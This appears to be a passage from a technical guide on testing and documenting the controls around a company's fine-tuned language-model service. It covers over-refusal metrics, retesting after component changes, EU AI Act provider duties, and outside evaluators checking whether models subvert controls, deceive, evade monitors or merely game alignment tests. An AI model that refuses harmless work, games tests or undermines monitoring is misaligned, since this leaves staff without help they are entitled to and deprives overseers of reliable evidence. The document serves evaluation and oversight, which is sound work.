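A company can improve its score on harmful requests by making the service refuse almost everything. To catch this, each row with a control that can refuse requests also needs a test set of harmless ones. Some should come from ordinary work, with personal details removed. Others should look alarming to a crude filter, such as a question about how to kill a stuck database query or a request to list the staff fired last year, because a service can score almost perfectly on easy requests and still refuse harmless ones like these.

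The service can refuse a harmless request in more than one place. If the model wrongly refuses a share a and the guard blocks a share b of the requests that remain, the total is:

total mistaken refusals = a + (1 − a)b

With a at 2% and b at 0.5%, staff get mistaken refusals on about 2.5% of harmless requests. The test should record which component caused each refusal, since the model team can't fix the guard's errors by training a new adapter. It should also count useless replies, such as an empty query, which help the analyst no more than a refusal does.

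When a component changes, the team should send the same requests to the old and new versions and compare the two responses to each request. Suppose the new version refuses 15 of 500 harmless requests that the old one answered, and answers 5 that the old one refused. The refusal rate has risen by only 2 percentage points. But if the two versions were equally likely to refuse, the 20 changed results would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time, so the rise is probably real.

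An update can also change which requests the model refuses without changing the average refusal rate. If the model started refusing 20 requests it used to answer and answering 20 it used to refuse, 20 tasks that used to work would now fail. If most of those tasks came from one department, the company might reasonably reject the update. Replies can vary between runs even when nothing has changed, so the team should run the old version twice to measure the normal variation.

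The service manager should set the acceptable limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a team close to its deadline may decide that whatever it measured is acceptable. In related advice, NIST says organisations should not deploy a model that fails the quality metrics they have set.

### Which changes trigger which tests

After each change, a small team is better off working out which test results the change has made unreliable than repeating every test. Repeating them all would be safest, but the team would soon start to skip some. In the example, a new base model affects all four versions, while a retrained "sql-lora" affects two, because "sql-style" contains the old adapter.

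| Change | Tests to repeat | Test for mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| New base version | Check that each adapter matches the new base; rebuild the merge; test refusals on all four versions; test the guard on new replies | Harmless set on all four versions |
| New or retrained adapter | File checks and backdoor scan; refusals with and without it; rebuild and test any merge that contains it | Harmless set on the adapter and each affected merge |
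| New merge, strength or merging method | Refusals in plain and disguised wording; every skill the merge should keep | Harmless set on the exact merged file |
| New guard threshold | Recount misses from stored scores; send harmful requests through the whole path | Recount false alarms, then run a trial without blocking |
| New route to the server | Check keys, permissions, guard and logging on that route; confirm that direct calls still fail | Harmless set through the new route, including long prompts and retries |

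A new base version is the most expensive change because it may make the adapters unusable. Aharon and colleagues found that even an adapter for Llama 3 can do serious damage when used on Llama 3.1. The company should plan to retrain both adapters and to keep the old stack available until the new one passes testing.

Testing a new guard threshold takes much less computation, because the guard's score for an exchange doesn't depend on the threshold. The security team can reuse the stored scores without running either model. Suppose 3 of 6,000 harmless exchanges scored above the old threshold and 30 score above the new one. The false alarm rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.5%, which at 2,000 harmless requests a day means about ten mistaken blocks a day instead of one. The team can confirm the estimate on live traffic by logging what the guard would have blocked.

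If a new route uses the same guard with the same settings, the test has to establish that traffic on the route reaches the guard, but it doesn't have to measure the guard again.

Some changes come from outside the company. A provider can silently update a hosted model, which CIS lists among the reasons a model's behaviour may shift, and people can invent a new jailbreak while the stack stays the same. Monthly tests would catch some of these problems. The team should also add any real failure to the test set, after running the old set to confirm that it missed the problem.

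Sometimes a serious flaw forces the company to update before it can finish every test. The service manager could then release the new version to a few users and list the skipped tests in the "known gap" column, with a date for completing them. The alternative is to take the service offline, which is usually acceptable for a database assistant but may not be for a service used in a hospital.

### Who is answerable for a modified model in the EU

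The owner of a row in the map may not be the party with the legal duty. The EU's AI Act places some duties on the provider of a general-purpose model and others on the provider of a system built with it. When a company fine-tunes someone else's model, there is also a legal question of whether the result counts as a new model with a new provider.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose models use training compute to decide. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if:

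C_modification > C_original / 3

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A company that can't find or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model falls into the Act's "systemic risk" category. A company that exceeds the threshold on an ordinary model has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the changes and any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the heavier duties for systemic-risk models.

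Very few adapters will come close to the one-third threshold. The 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model was pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so passing the threshold would take more than 7 trillion further tokens. An adapter trained on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, uses 15 million tokens, or about 1/490,000 of the threshold.

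The developer of the base model would therefore remain the model's provider in nearly every deployment like the one in the map. This makes sense for documentation, because a small company can't describe how someone else pretrained a model. But the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of the effect on safety. Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can undo many of a model's refusals, and merging two adapters takes no training. A company well below the compute threshold may still be the only party that knows the refusals have changed.

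The company's duties also depend on how it uses the system it puts into service. If it started using the database assistant to rank job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even if the model's weights stayed the same. The map should therefore record the intended use alongside the components.

The one-third figure is the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation. The Commission can also revise its guidelines, so a company that relies on the figure should record its own estimate of compute and the date of the guidelines it used.

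### What outside evaluators can check

A company's own tests reflect its blind spots and commercial interests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also need to see more than the final model. Many risks depend on the controls and procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, which an evaluator with only an API key can't check.

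Anthropic has gone furthest towards giving outsiders that view. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its conclusions but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

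Under similar limits, an evaluator can publish its disagreement with a developer even if readers can't see all the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) drew on a private version of the report and other non-public data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

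OpenAI took a narrower approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their tasks relate to different parts of a control map. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's monitors missed. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement to test a monitor.

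The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study in which six people examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal values, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

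The agreements restrict what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce and Apollo can both say publicly when a restriction affected their conclusions.

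Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. That criticism seems fair, although the pilot could still find real faults. Transluce will publish which requests for more access OpenAI declined, and it expects a deeper assessment in early 2027.

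Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its pilot helps meet that commitment. The pledge could lead to more inspections of controls at the leading developers, but those inspections won't cover "sql-lora". OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, not on customers' adapters or endpoints. A company that runs its own stack has to find its own assessor and give them the map, the stored replies and a test account on every route.

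### Whether a map shows that controls work

The main objection to control maps is that a company can fill in every row and still run an unsafe service. Much of the audit evidence that the Cloud Security Alliance lists, such as model documentation, logs and security configurations, shows that somebody set up a control. The list also includes tests of a system's output, which are better evidence of safety, but a company can choose easy tests. A complete map may therefore reassure managers more than it should.

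Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests, so an auditor can confirm that a company ran a test without knowing what the score means.

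This objection is stronger for some rows than others. The vLLM server either accepts an unlisted adapter or rejects it, and anyone with access can repeat the test. A refusal rate is less certain because it depends on the requests and the grader, but the team can estimate the error. No accepted test can yet show that a capable agent will never work against its operator. A map that marks all three "passed" is misleading, so the evidence column should describe the test and its result, including the number of requests and failures.

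The company can also check its tests by planting faults in an isolated copy of the service. The model team might load an adapter known to have lost its refusals, raise the guard's threshold or open a direct route to the server. If the refusal test still passes with the weakened adapter loaded, its earlier passes were very little evidence that refusals were working.

Suppose the team plants ten faults and the tests find seven. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so the exercise gives only a rough idea of how good the tests are, and it covers only faults that somebody thought of. The three misses are the most useful result, because the team now knows which rows had been passing without good reason.
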